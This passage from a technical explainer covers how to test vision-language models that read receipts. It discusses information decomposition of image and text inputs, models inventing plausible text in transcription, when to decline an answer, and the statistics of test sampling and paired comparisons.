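The company should choose its scale before the test and report all four accuracies. Percentage points suit its own decision, because each point of accuracy lost means ten more wrongly decided claims per thousand.

### What each input says about the answer

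Partial information decomposition (PID) measures how much an ordinary answer depends on combining the receipt with the claim, which a two-by-two test doesn't show. It uses the four-part split from the first section: redundant (R), image-only (U_image), text-only (U_text) and synergistic (S) information.

The unit is the bit, the information gained by learning which of two equally likely answers is right. If I stands for the information an input gives about the answer, the parts must satisfy

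I(image) = R + U_image

I(text) = R + U_text

I(image and text) = R + U_image + U_text + S

Suppose a receipt and a claim each show either 43.50 or 48.50, with the two amounts equally likely and drawn independently. Half of the pairs match, so learning whether a pair matches gives 1 bit of information. A person who sees only a receipt for 48.50 still has a 50% chance of being right about the match, so the receipt alone gives 0 bits, as does the claim alone. Together they give 1 bit. None of the parts can be negative, so R, U_image and U_text are zero and S is 1 bit.

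In real use, most claims match. If 90% do, and both amounts stay equally common, the answer carries only 0.47 bits of information, all of it still synergy. A smaller number of bits doesn't mean that the task depends less on combining the inputs. The zeros also explain why checking receipts and claims separately can't detect wrong pairings. A later section covers the problem this creates for monitoring.

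The three equations don't always determine all four unknowns. Suppose the checker had to report both amounts instead of comparing them. Each input would give 1 bit and the two together 2 bits, so R and S must be equal, but the equations don't determine their size. The I_min rule, from the original 2010 proposal for PID, makes both 1 bit. A 2014 definition by Bertschinger and colleagues makes both zero. It keeps the relation between each input and the answer fixed, finds the combination with the least total information, and counts anything above that minimum as synergy. Zero is more sensible here, since the two amounts are unrelated.

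### The correct answer or the model's answer

The "answer" in these equations can be the correct one or the one the model gives. Using the correct answer measures the information in the test set. Using the model's answer measures the information the model acts on. In the example above, the test always contains 1 bit of synergy, but four imaginary checkers use it very differently:

| Checker | Accuracy | Synergy in its answers | Text-only information in its answers |
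|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the amounts correctly | 100% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Compares them, then gives the opposite answer | 0% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Answers "matches" if the claim is 48.50 | 50% | 0 | 1 bit |
| Always answers "matches" | 50% | 0 | 0 |

High synergy in a model's answers therefore shows that it combines its inputs, but not that it combines them correctly.

Ryan, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning*, added written captions to the text in Hateful Memes, a dataset of images with text. In the training portion, they estimated that redundant information rose by 319% and image-only information fell by 51%. They report that training on more redundant data cut errors caused by the images by up to 38.3%. This is plausible because a system can rely on one input when the other is damaged, as the expense checker could with a bank record. In a test, however,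 redundancy is a drawback because it lets a system answer more of the questions without the image.

### Estimates for large models

Unlike in the two-amount example, nobody can list every possible image and question, so researchers have to estimate the four parts. Xiu, Luo and Nakayama (2026) did this for 26 open models with 0.5 to 90 billion parameters in *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models*. They ran each multiple-choice question with both inputs, with noise in place of the image's vectors, and with noise in place of the text's vectors. A small neural network then used the probabilities that the model gave to each option, but not the correct answers, to estimate the minimum that the 2014 definition requires.

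The models used much more synergy on two of the four tests, MMBench and POPE, than on Reefknot and PMC-VQA, where they relied more on text-only information. The table gives rank correlations across the 26 models.

| Test | Synergy and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
|---|---|---|
| MMBench (general questions) | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
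| Reefknot (relations between objects) | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA (medicine) | 0.43 | 0.40 |

Model families also differed consistently, with Qwen and InternVL models generally relying more on synergy and Gemma 3 and Cambrian models more on text. On MMBench, for example, synergy was 1.11 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.17 for Gemma3-4B.

How Xiu and colleagues removed the text may have affected these results. They replaced all of it with noise, presumably including the answer options and the instruction to reply with a letter. In one published example, all four models then gave every option a probability of 25%. If image-only runs usually end this way, the image alone will appear to carry almost no information, whatever the model does with images. R and U_image must then be close to zero, and they did find both consistently small. Synergy becomes roughly the total information minus the information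 from the text alone, which is close to a text-only control expressed in bits. That would explain part of the correlation between synergy and the accuracy lost without the image.

Xiu and colleagues also checked whether their results changed with how they summarized the vectors or treated low-confidence predictions. Neither choice mattered much, and the estimate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MMBench was 1.112 every time. They didn't report varying the noise, although they acknowledge that their results depend on it.

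Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found broadly the same patterns in 20 models on six tests. They used the same estimator, BATCH, so their results support the findings but not the estimator itself. They also applied BATCH to video and sound, keeping the question in every run. On questions meant to require both, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had 1.42 bits of video-only information, 0.65 bits of sound-only information and 0.32 bits of synergy. This shows that the estimator doesn't always produce high synergy, but it also fits the suspicion that removing the question inflates synergy.

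The estimates may still be useful for weighting training examples. When Fang and colleagues gave more weight to examples that seemed to need better use of both inputs, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.3% on the MMStar benchmark, compared with 62.0% after ordinary training. Gemma3-12B did worse with this method than with ordinary training, scoring 54.3% compared with 56.2%.

### Two estimators, opposite results

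Wu and colleagues, whose measurements inside two LLaVA models came up earlier, used a different estimator and found little synergy. Both they and Xiu and colleagues studied LLaVA-1.5-7B. In Xiu's results, synergy jumps at the final layer while text-only information drops sharply. In Wu's, text-only information dominates there, at about 82% of the total. The two studies differ in several ways:

| | Xiu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
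|---|---|---|
| Image and text | Vectors entering the language model | Vectors at the image and question positions in each layer |
| Answer | The model's prediction | The correct answer, or the model's score for it (the descriptions differ) |
| Definition of redundancy | Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014 | I_min |
| Questions | MMBench and PMC-VQA | Six kinds from GQA, a set about everyday photographs |

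The choice of vectors is a more likely cause of the disagreement than the definition of redundancy, because by the later layers the vectors at the question positions can already contain information from the image. The definition can't explain the disagreement by itself, since I_min never gives less synergy than the 2014 definition when both are computed exactly on the same data.

Wu's abstract puts synergy below 2%, but in the detailed results for LLaVA-1.5-7B it averages 1.28 bits out of 22.28, or about 6%, and reaches 11% on questions about categories. If the target is an answer label, 22.28 bits would require about five million equally likely answers, far more than these questions plausibly have. Wu and colleagues advise caution about the absolute values and put more trust in the ranking of the four parts.

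Wu and colleagues propose that the model translates image information into the question's vectors. To test this, they blocked the question positions from receiving information directly from the image positions in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. If most of the text-only information had come from the image by this route, it should have fallen steeply. Instead, it rose by up to 9.5% on three of the six kinds of question and fell by at most 3.3% on the others. They interpret the increases as compensation by later layers, but the result is at least as consistent with the text-only estimate mostly measuring something other than translated image information.

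A buyer therefore shouldn't compare synergy figures from different estimators or set a pass mark in bits. The ranking of models within one study is more credible, especially when it agrees with how accuracy changes after an image is removed or swapped.

### Simpler measures from 2020 to 2022

Three older measures avoid estimating information, but each misses something.

EMAP, from *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?* (2020), asks how well a model would do if image and text could only contribute separately. The tester pairs every text with every image, records the model's score for each possible answer, and calculates

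Additive score = average for this text + average for this image − overall average

The drop in accuracy from the real scores to the additive ones shows how much the model gains from interaction. In the two-amount example, suppose a perfect checker scores +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Every average is zero, so every additive score is zero too, and accuracy falls from 100% to chance, which is 50%. A checker that relies only on round numbers in the claim would lose no accuracy.

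EMAP requires many model runs, since 500 receipts and 500 claims make 250,000 pairs. It also needs numerical scores, which some commercial systems don't provide. EMAP suits the expense checker because any receipt can be paired with any claim, but in a mixed benchmark it would pair a question about a chart's axis with a photograph of a dog. If accuracy doesn't drop, EMAP alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the image, the text or both.

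The *Perceptual Score* (2021) measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each input. It is the accuracy with all inputs minus the accuracy after removing one input's influence, divided by a normalizing value. A negative score means that the input made the model less accurate. Testers remove an input's influence by shuffling it across cases, for example by giving each claim a random receipt. *SHAPE* (2022) points out that some shuffled inputs come from cases with the same correct answer and others from cases with a different one. These have opposing effects that can cancel out in the score, which is also a reason to keep same-label and opposite-label X-ray swaps separate. The score can also miss redundancy. If a note repeats the receipt's total and the checker follows the note, the receipt scores zero even if the checker can read it.

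*MM-SHAP* (2022) measures how much a model's output depends on the text and how much on the image, without using accuracy. It builds on Shapley values, which measure how much each word or image patch changes the output, averaged over different combinations of the others. The text and image shares add up to 100%. For example, a version of the model ALBEF trained to answer questions had an average text share of 62.4% on one benchmark, while a version trained to find described objects had 56.0%. The first version gave the same answer to every caption on that benchmark, so we can't tell from its share whether it used the text well.

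Each modality's share of the credit also doesn't show whether image and text interact or their effects add. Suppose one checker's score rises by 1 only when it has both the receipt image and the text of the claim, while another's rises by 0.5 for each input independently. Shapley values assign 50% of the credit to the image and 50% to the text for both checkers.

### Diagnosing a benchmark question by question

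Averages for a whole benchmark don't show which questions need both inputs. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, introduced SRCoD, a method that sorts individual questions into four groups: redundant, mainly visual, mainly textual and synergistic. They ran 14 models on each question with both inputs, with only the image, with only the question, and with neither, always showing the answer options. They then fitted a model of the form

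Log-odds of a right answer = base + image + text + joint term

The joint term is an interaction on the log-odds scale that applies only when the model has both the image and the text. SRCoD combines this term with a separate PID estimate for each question and gives uncertain estimates less weight.

To check the results, Zhang and colleagues collected human labels for 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks: ScienceQA, MMMU and SEED-Bench. They kept only questions that most people could answer when shown the image, question and options. For each of these, five people then saw only the image and options, and five saw only the question and options. If at least three of the five answered correctly, that input counted as sufficient. Questions for which neither input was sufficient counted as synergistic.

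| Method | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| PID estimate alone | 34.6% |
| Simple differences in the models' accuracy | 41.5% |
| M3IRT, an earlier method that uses only the models' answers | 55.8% |
| SRCoD | 61.3% |

SRCoD did best but still disagreed with the human label on almost four questions in ten. On MMMU, it beat simple accuracy differences by only 4.5 points (54.8% against 50.3%).

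Some of the disagreement may come from the labels. One ScienceQA question has only two options, a black rockfish and a sea otter. If five people guess between two options, at least three will be right half the time. A two-option question that needs both inputs would therefore get the synergistic label only a quarter of the time. With four options, it would get that label about 80% of the time.

"Redundant" can also mean that each input offers its own shortcut. In one SEED-Bench question, people choose which object has a green blanket on its back: a bicycle, a car, a horse or a building. They could pick the horse from the text alone, using common sense, or from the picture alone, because horses dominate it. Neither requires matching the blanket to the animal.

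The shares in the profile that SRCoD gives each question are easy to misread as percentages of the evidence. Suppose models score 100% on an expense claim with both inputs and 50% in the other three conditions. The pair contains only synergy, but the formula assigns 35% to synergy and about 22% to each of the other groups. The largest share still identifies the right group. The results also depend on the models used. Zhang and colleagues warn that the method may overestimate synergy if, for example, the models are bad at reading molecular diagrams.

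The expense company can design its test to require both inputs, instead of estimating afterwards how much the test depends on both. It can take two receipts with different totals, write a claim matching each total, and test all four pairings of receipt and claim. A checker that uses only the receipt, or only the claim, will be right on exactly two of the four. A checker that guesses at random will get all four right once in 16 tries on average, but repeating the test with other amounts would reveal that it is guessing.

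## When the model writes plausible text that the image does not show

A language model can always produce a likely next character, even when a photograph no longer shows which character is correct. The text-only controls tested the extreme case, where the model had no image. With a poor photograph, most of the output still comes from the page, so the invented parts are harder to notice.

### How expectations replace evidence

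Suppose a receipt lists two set menus at 24.25 each, a discount of 5.00 in faint print, and a total of 43.50. The menus add up to 48.50, so anyone who missed the discount would expect that total. Bayes' rule combines this expectation with the image:

Odds of 43.50 over 48.50 = odds from context × how much better the image fits 43.50

Suppose the context makes 48.50 five times as likely as 43.50. In a sharp scan, the second digit looks 1,000 times more like a 3 than an 8, so the combined odds are 1,000/5, or 200 to 1 for 43.50. In a blurred photograph, it looks only twice as much like a 3, so the combined odds are 2/5, or 2.5 to 1 for 48.50. The blurred image still favours the correct total, 43.50, but the context outweighs it. A vision-language model doesn't calculate these odds explicitly and may weigh the image and context badly, but context still has more influence on its answer when the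 image is less clear.

Nothing about the output "48.50" shows that it is wrong. Traditional OCR relies much less on what the text is likely to say, so it more often fails visibly. It might return "4B.5O", which software can reject because it isn't a number. This advantage is smaller for amounts than for words, though, because traditional OCR can also misread the 3 as an 8 and return an equally believable amount.

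### A low error rate with the wrong total

The usual measure of transcription is the character error rate, which is the edit distance divided by the length of the correct text. Suppose the receipt has 400 characters. One system gets everything right except one character in the total, which it gives as 48.50, so its error rate is 1/400, or 0.25%. Another gets 12 characters wrong in the restaurant's address and the thank-you message, for an error rate of 3%. The first system's error rate is 12 times lower, but only the second gives the company the right amount.

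*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, 2026) reports plausible but invented text in transcriptions of 175 microfilm pages, mostly typewritten documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship. Qwen 3.6 in reasoning mode had the lowest median character error rate, 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for DocTR, the best traditional system. Qwen's mean was 11.17% because it did very badly on a few pages.

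The low median also hid smaller errors that changed the meaning. Models added names to lists of people and replaced one person or country with another, usually where the print was clear. These documents are evidence in human rights investigations, where one invented name can do more harm than many misspelled words.

Where a model accepted free-form instructions, Gardella and colleagues told it not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" for anything unreadable. In one area with no recoverable text, most of the models they show wrote plausible words anyway. Different models wrote different words, which suggests that the words came from the models' priors. The models also corrected spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelled "avejas" (bees) but not "permamentes" (permanent).

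The study describes examples of invented text but doesn't count them, so it doesn't show how often models produce it. DocTR had a lower median error rate than two of the vision-language models, so the study also doesn't show that such models are always more accurate on average.

### Transcribing nonsense

Researchers can measure the effect of expectations more directly by changing characters in a text and then rendering it as a clear image. The correct transcription is the altered text, so a system that turns it back into normal language makes an error.

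In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) did this with Ancient Greek and Arabic. In the strongest version, they shuffled all the letters in each sentence but kept the word lengths. The table gives the median increase in character error rate, in percentage points.

| System | Type | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | Traditional | 2.79 | 2.53 |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 6.05 | 5.65 |
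| LightOnOCR-1B | Vision-language | 12.61 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | Vision-language | 12.62 | 23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Vision-language | 16.85 | 10.55 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | Vision-language | 17.09 | 11.32 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Vision-language | 42.45 | 26.24 |

Every vision-language model moved further from the displayed text than either traditional system did. Shuffling whole words had little effect, adding at most 0.62 points in Greek and 1.65 in Arabic. Expectations about spelling therefore seem to matter more than those about word order.

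This doesn't prove that the models were repairing the text, because they may just be worse at reading unfamiliar sequences of characters, as Karamolegkou and colleagues acknowledge. Shuffling the whole sentence also leaves a model little to repair, since no single word keeps its original letters.

In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) altered about 5% of the characters in 1,455 pages of English, Chinese and Korean, then checked whether systems restored the original words, for example by reading "prbolem" as "problem". In English, scrambling the letters inside words raised the word error rate by 6.90 points for InternVL3.5-4B, 2.29 for Qwen3.5-4B and 0.17 for Tesseract. Of the scrambled words that olmOCR-2-7B got wrong, it had restored 58.63% to the original, compared with 27.35% for Qwen3.5-4B and none for the traditional systems.

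Replacing a word's letters with random ones leaves nothing to restore, and it did less harm than scrambling them. Replacement raised Qwen3.5-4B's word error rate by 0.81 points, and scrambling raised it about 2.8 times as much. This is partly because Lee and colleagues scrambled more words than they replaced (7.3% against 4.1%), but that would explain only a 1.8-fold difference. This result is better evidence of repair than the Greek and Arabic results.

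The problem is avoidable. In English, Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the scrambled words, and its error rate rose by at most 0.23 points under any of the changes, about the same as traditional OCR. Traditional OCR can also be less faithful than a vision-language model. In Korean, random letters raised Tesseract's error rate by 3.59 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 1.41.

Altered words also affected the transcription of the normal words around them. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on words that Lee and colleagues left unchanged rose to 7.3 times its level on the original pages. Testers should therefore score both the damaged and undamaged parts of a page.

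A wrong but fluent word doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignored the image. To check this, Karamolegkou and colleagues measured how much the image raised the probability of each token in a model's own output:

Image gain = log p(token given image and prompt) − log p(token given prompt)

In olmOCR-2-7B's Greek transcriptions, wrong whole words had a lower image gain than minor errors such as a wrong accent, so they depended less on the page. In Qwen3-VL-8B's transcriptions, wrong whole words had a higher image gain than minor errors, so some of them may be misreadings that happened to form other words.

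On real scans, too, traditional OCR makes plausible errors, but they are a smaller share of its errors than of the vision-language models'. When the systems misread the letters of an Arabic word, the result was a real word in 44.5% of cases for the vision-language models, 34.3% for Tesseract and 21.9% for Kraken, so a spelling check would miss many errors from all of them.

### When context repairs real damage

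A model's expectations about likely text can also help it read a damaged page. In *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both*, the vision-language reader lost only about 7 points of accuracy on low-resolution, watermarked images that simulated scans. With Tesseract, accuracy on the same 217 tasks fell from 82.5% to 24.4%.

The benchmark's designers invented the numbers in these documents, so the vision-language reader could not have remembered them and must have read most of them from the pixels. Its advantage over Tesseract therefore can't be just lucky guessing, although Tesseract's errors may also have contributed by disrupting the software that divides each page into blocks.

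Each task also required the label of the block that contained the evidence, such as b06. Tesseract garbled these labels so badly that none matched, while the vision-language reader got them all right. The researchers attribute the reader's success to context, which is plausible because b06 follows b05, but they didn't test this separately.

The labels in the real test documents followed no such pattern. This may partly explain why the same reader did so badly on them, though those scans were also dirtier and the documents longer. Invoice numbers are more like these labels, and a reader that completes sequences may even change an out-of-order invoice number to fit the pattern.

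Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked Qwen3-VL-8B to correct transcripts from context alone, without the images. This significantly improved the results of four of the seven Greek systems but worsened those of six of the seven Arabic ones. A company that adds such a correction step should test it in each language the company handles.

### KIE-HVQA and hidden characters

Clear nonsense text tests whether a model overrides what is printed. For photographs, a tester also needs to know what the model does when the print is gone. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, introduced KIE-HVQA, a benchmark of 400 questions about identity cards, receipts, invoices, prescriptions and similar documents. They blurred or covered parts of the answers and recorded, at the level of pixels, which characters were still reliable. The model should treat each character according to its condition:

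- copy a clear character
- copy a damaged but recognizable character, and flag it as damaged
- leave a space for an unrecognizable character

The benchmark compares the model's clear characters, unclear characters and final text with the correct versions. Each score is a similarity, equal to one minus the edit distance, and the table gives it as a percentage.

| Model | Clear | Unclear | Final text | Average |
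|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.78 | 36.13 | 31.74 | 30.21 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.77 | 33.73 | 26.17 | 26.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.94 | 34.64 | 33.53 | 35.03 |
| He and colleagues' 7B model | 55.45 | 61.34 | 57.35 | 58.05 |

He et al. trained their own model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and attribute its lead of about 28 points over GPT-4o to fewer invented characters, but the table doesn't establish this. GPT-4o did worse on clear characters than on unclear ones, which would be strange if the scores mainly measured invention. On an ordinary test of extracting information from documents, GPT-4o scored 163, not far below the new model's 183. Much of the gap more likely arose because GPT-4o didn't sort characters into clear and unclear in the required way, whereas the new model was rewarded during training for these same three scores.

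The similarity score also can't distinguish invention from excessive caution. Suppose an identity number is 4971 and a smear hides the 7, so the correct output is "49 1". A model that answers "4921" has invented a digit, while one that answers "4  1" has left out the readable 9. Both answers are one character off and score 0.75. An office that issues documents would much prefer the second error, because a clerk can see the gap.

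KIE-HVQA provides some evidence that training can improve how a model handles damage. When He and colleagues rewarded their model only for clear characters, it scored 44.15 on unclear ones, compared with 61.34 when they used all three rewards. However, all the damage was simulated, and vision-language models helped judge which characters were still visible.

### What the test needs to include

A test for invented text needs codes, names and amounts that context can't predict. To check whether an item is predictable, a tester can blank it out of a correct transcript and have a text-only language model fill it in several times. If the language model is often right, a correct answer from the vision-language system is weak evidence that it read that item in the image. The test also needs items for which context predicts the wrong answer, such as the total on the discounted receipt. Predictable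 items still belong in the test because they occur in real use, but they need a separate score.

Some test items must be unreadable. The expense company could photograph receipts with glare over the total and ask two people to read the total from each photograph. If neither can, the item counts as unreadable, even though the company knows the total from the paper receipt. Where the individual prices are visible, the checker could calculate the total from them. The company has to decide in advance whether to accept a calculated total, and it should require the checker to label it as calculated.

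The test also needs readable items alongside the unreadable ones, so that a model can't score well by always declining. *Benchmarking Visual LLMs Resilience to Unanswerable Questions on Visually Rich Documents* (Napolitano, Cagliero and Battiloro, 2026) altered questions so that the document no longer answered them, for example by changing a year, and ran 12 models on each page of the document. The best model declined on every page for 59.9% of the questions in one test set and 58.1% in the other. A model that always declined would have scored 100%, because none of the questions had an answer.

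Napolitano and colleagues found that models did better when the prompt included a warning that a question might be unanswerable. This is worth trying on receipts, but in their tests the print was readable and the questions contained wrong details. A receipt with glare is closer to the Uruguayan examples, in which models did not follow a similar instruction.

The results should show correct, wrong and declined answers separately. Here are invented results for 1,000 photographs when the company asks the checker for the total:

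| Photographs | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 readable | 846 | 27 | 27 |
| 100 unreadable | 0 | 40 | 60 |

Any total for an unreadable photograph counts as wrong here, even if it matches the paper, because a lucky guess can't be relied on. Plain accuracy would be 84.6%, but it counts the 60 sensible refusals as failures. In the table, 40 of the 67 wrong totals come from the unreadable tenth of the photographs. A better rule for declining could prevent those 40 errors, which better reading would do little to reduce.

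### Accuracy against the share answered

A system that declines more often will usually be right more often when it does answer. A tester therefore has to report two figures together:

Accuracy on answered items = correct / (correct + wrong)

Share answered = (correct + wrong) / all items

In the example above, these are 92.7% and 91.3%. Either figure alone is easy to improve by making the other worse.

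In *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a method for deciding when to decline to give a reading, which works with any model. The model reads an image five times, once unchanged and four times after small shifts, crops or changes of scale. In the default setting, the system releases the most common reading only if at least half of the usable outputs agree on it and the rest aren't too different.

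They tried this with LLaVA-Phi3, a small model, on 3,000 pictures of single words. The published percentages work out to roughly these counts:

| Outputs | Number | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, if the model always answers | 3,000 | 2,101 | 899 | 70.0% |
| Released | 2,685 | 2,059 | 626 | 76.7% |
| Withheld | 315 | 42 | 273 | 13.2% |

Most of the answers the method withheld were wrong, but about 70% of the wrong answers still got through. It did much better against runaway text, reducing the number of outputs that needed at least two edits per character of the correct text from about 101 to one. In the Arabic study by Karamolegkou and colleagues, 49 lines with this kind of failure, where LightOnOCR-1B produced repeated text, had an average character error rate of 6,894%.

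The difference probably arises because runaway text changes when the image shifts slightly, while a believable misreading can stay the same. If context leads the expense checker to read 43.50 as 48.50, it may do so in all five versions, and their agreement would be falsely reassuring. The method also costs about 4.5 times as much as a single reading, and single words are much simpler than a crumpled receipt.

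How strict to be depends on what each outcome costs. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, answering has an expected cost of p times the cost of a wrong answer. Declining is cheaper when

p > cost of declining / cost of a wrong answer

Suppose the company spends 1 euro in staff time each time the model declines to answer. The next table gives invented results for 1,000 photographs at four settings, with the total cost if a wrong answer costs 20 euros and if it costs 5.

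| Setting | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on answered | Cost at 20 euros | Cost at 5 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 900 | 100 | 0 | 90.0% | 2,000 | 500 |
| Lenient | 864 | 36 | 100 | 96.0% | 820 | 280 |
| Strict | 693 | 7 | 300 | 99.0% | 440 | 335 |
| Very strict | 399 | 1 | 600 | 99.8% | 620 | 605 |

The strict setting is cheapest when a wrong answer costs 20 euros, and the lenient setting is cheapest when it costs 5 euros. The very strict setting has the highest accuracy but is never the best choice, because staff would have to check hundreds of photographs that the checker could read.

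The company should compare the checker's results on scans and photographs of the same receipts, at the same setting. Suppose the checker answers 95% of the scans with 99% accuracy. If it answers only 70% of the photographs, still with 99% accuracy, the photographs take more staff time but cause few wrong payments. If it still answers 95% of the photographs but with only 90% accuracy, it is answering when it should have asked for a better picture.

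## Choosing test cases, sample sizes and pass criteria

When the company compares scans with photographs, the results apply only to receipts like the ones it tested, and their precision depends on the number of receipts. Before running the checker, the company therefore has to decide which receipts to include, how many it needs and what result would be good enough.

### From the intended use to a sample

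The company can start by listing what the checker must handle: phone models, lighting, languages, types of document (restaurant receipts, taxi receipts, hotel bills) and the employees who send them. It then needs to sample from real inputs, such as all the photographs employees submitted in the last three months. A random sample of these contains each condition in roughly its actual proportion, including combinations nobody thought to list, such as a crumpled hotel bill photographed in a taxi at night. The list helps to find gaps in the past submissions. If the Warsaw office will start using the app next month, for example, there may be hardly any Polish receipts, in which case the company has to collect some.

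Random sampling works badly for rare conditions. If 2% of receipts are handwritten, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. At 60% accuracy, the 95% interval for those 20 would be about 21 points either way, which is useless. The company can include 200 handwritten receipts instead, as in this invented test:

| Condition | Share in use | Number tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed, good light | 85% | 500 | 94% |
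| Printed, poor light | 13% | 300 | 80% |
| Handwritten | 2% | 200 | 60% |

The interval for handwritten receipts is now about 7 points either way. But the checker got 830 of the 1,000 receipts right, and 83% is too low an estimate of its accuracy in use because the test contains too many hard receipts. Weighting each condition by its share in use corrects this:

0.85 × 94 + 0.13 × 80 + 0.02 × 60 = 91.5%

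The company has to know each condition's share to do this. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical framework with no experiments, recommends reporting each condition separately, along with their unweighted average, when the shares are unknown or unstable. Invented shares would make the overall figure look more certain than it is.

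The number of amounts in each document also affects weighting. If the company measures transcription accuracy across all amounts, a hotel bill with 40 amounts counts ten times as much as a taxi receipt with four. Lonkar's main measure avoids this by calculating an error rate for each document before averaging across documents.

The test set also needs extra false claims, because most employees are honest. If 2% of claims are false, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 false ones, too few to estimate reliably how often the checker approves them.

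### Keeping related receipts together

The company will probably adjust the checker before the final test, for example by rewording the prompt or choosing when the checker should decline. It needs one set of receipts for these adjustments and another for the test. Suppose a taxi firm prints the tip below the total, and the company rewords the prompt until the checker handles this. Testing on other receipts from the same firm would show whether the fix works for that layout, but not how well the checker handles new ones.

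All receipts with the same layout therefore belong on the same side of the split, as do the scan, photographs and edited copies of any one receipt. Receipts from one employee may also be photographed with the same phone, show the same desk in the background and come from the same restaurants. Grouping by both employee and restaurant can put nearly all receipts in one group, because colleagues eat at the same places. In that case, the company could run one test with new restaurants and another with new employees.

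Some public benchmarks have used the same templates in their training and test sets. *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (2023) found that 8 of the 50 test forms in FUNSD, a set of scanned forms, used the same template as at least one training form. In SROIE, a set of receipts, the same businesses appeared in both the training and test sets.

Strict separation limits what the test covers when there are few templates. *FormStruct-Bench* (2026) assigns each template entirely to either training or test, which leaves only 11 for the test. None of these come from two subject areas that supply about 43% of the training templates, so the results don't measure performance in those areas.

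A test with only new layouts can also underestimate accuracy in use. If most employees eat at the same few chains, the checker will mostly receive layouts the company has already used for its adjustments. *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (2023) addresses this by including layouts that are absent, rare or common in the training data. It takes at most 20 test documents from each absent or rare layout, so no single one dominates. The expense company could report accuracy on new and familiar layouts separately, then weight the two results by each group's share in use.

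### Why some receipts should stay private

Once test questions and answers are public, developers may train models on them, deliberately or not. In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this by comparing how well models predicted the exact text of a benchmark's training and test portions. A large difference suggests that a model trained on one portion. If there is no difference, the model may have trained on both portions or neither.

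The company's receipts aren't public, but the company may send them to a vendor's service every time it runs a test. It should check whether the contract lets the vendor train on them.

A private test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the company tries ten prompts on the same 1,000 receipts, and each prompt is truly right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 91.5% on average by luck alone. This advantage shrinks, but doesn't disappear, when the prompts tend to fail on the same receipts. Lonkar recommends reserving a sealed set for the final test and never using it to choose between versions.

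### The interval around a drop

Suppose the final test has 1,000 matched pairs, with these invented results:

| | Photograph right | Photograph wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Scan right | 880 | 70 |
| Scan wrong | 20 | 30 |

The checker is right on 95% of the scans and 90% of the photographs. Photographing the receipts lost 7% of the answers and gained 2%, so the drop is 5 points. Another 1,000 receipts would give a slightly different drop, and the standard error measures how much it would typically vary. If L is the share lost, G the share gained and n the number of pairs,

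Standard error = √((L + G − (L − G)²) / n)

= √((0.07 + 0.02 − 0.05²) / 1,000) = 0.0094

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or 1.8 points, so it runs from 3.2 to 6.8 points.

Now suppose the company had tested 1,000 scans and 1,000 photographs of different receipts, again with accuracies of 95% and 90%. The standard error would be

√((0.95 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.10) / 1,000) = 0.0117

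and the interval would be 2.3 points either way. Matching helps because many receipts are easy or hard in both versions, and these don't add to the uncertainty about the drop. The company would need about 1,570 receipts in each separate sample to equal the precision of 1,000 pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the same approach for comparing two models on the same questions, and calls the extra precision "free".

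The interval depends on the number of gains and losses as well as the net drop. If photographing the receipts had turned 5% of the answers from right to wrong and none from wrong to right, the drop would still be 5 points, but the interval would be only 1.4 points either way. Readers therefore can't calculate the paired interval from a report that gives only the two accuracies.

Comparing several vendors also requires adjusting for the number of comparisons. Five checkers make ten pairs. If all five were equally good and the tests were independent, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. *evalci* (2026) is standalone statistical software that makes every pairwise comparison and applies this adjustment.

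### Several photographs of one receipt

The formulas above assume that the pairs are independent. Suppose the company instead photographs 250 receipts four times each. It has 1,000 photographs, but its errors may cluster on particular receipts, as they did on particular questions in WildDoc. The design effect measures how much this reduces the information in the sample:

Design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

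Effective sample = number of photographs / design effect

Here m is the number of photographs per receipt, and ρ is the correlation between results on photographs of the same receipt. The effective sample size is 1,000 if ρ is 0, but only 250 if ρ is 1, because the extra photographs of each receipt then add no information.

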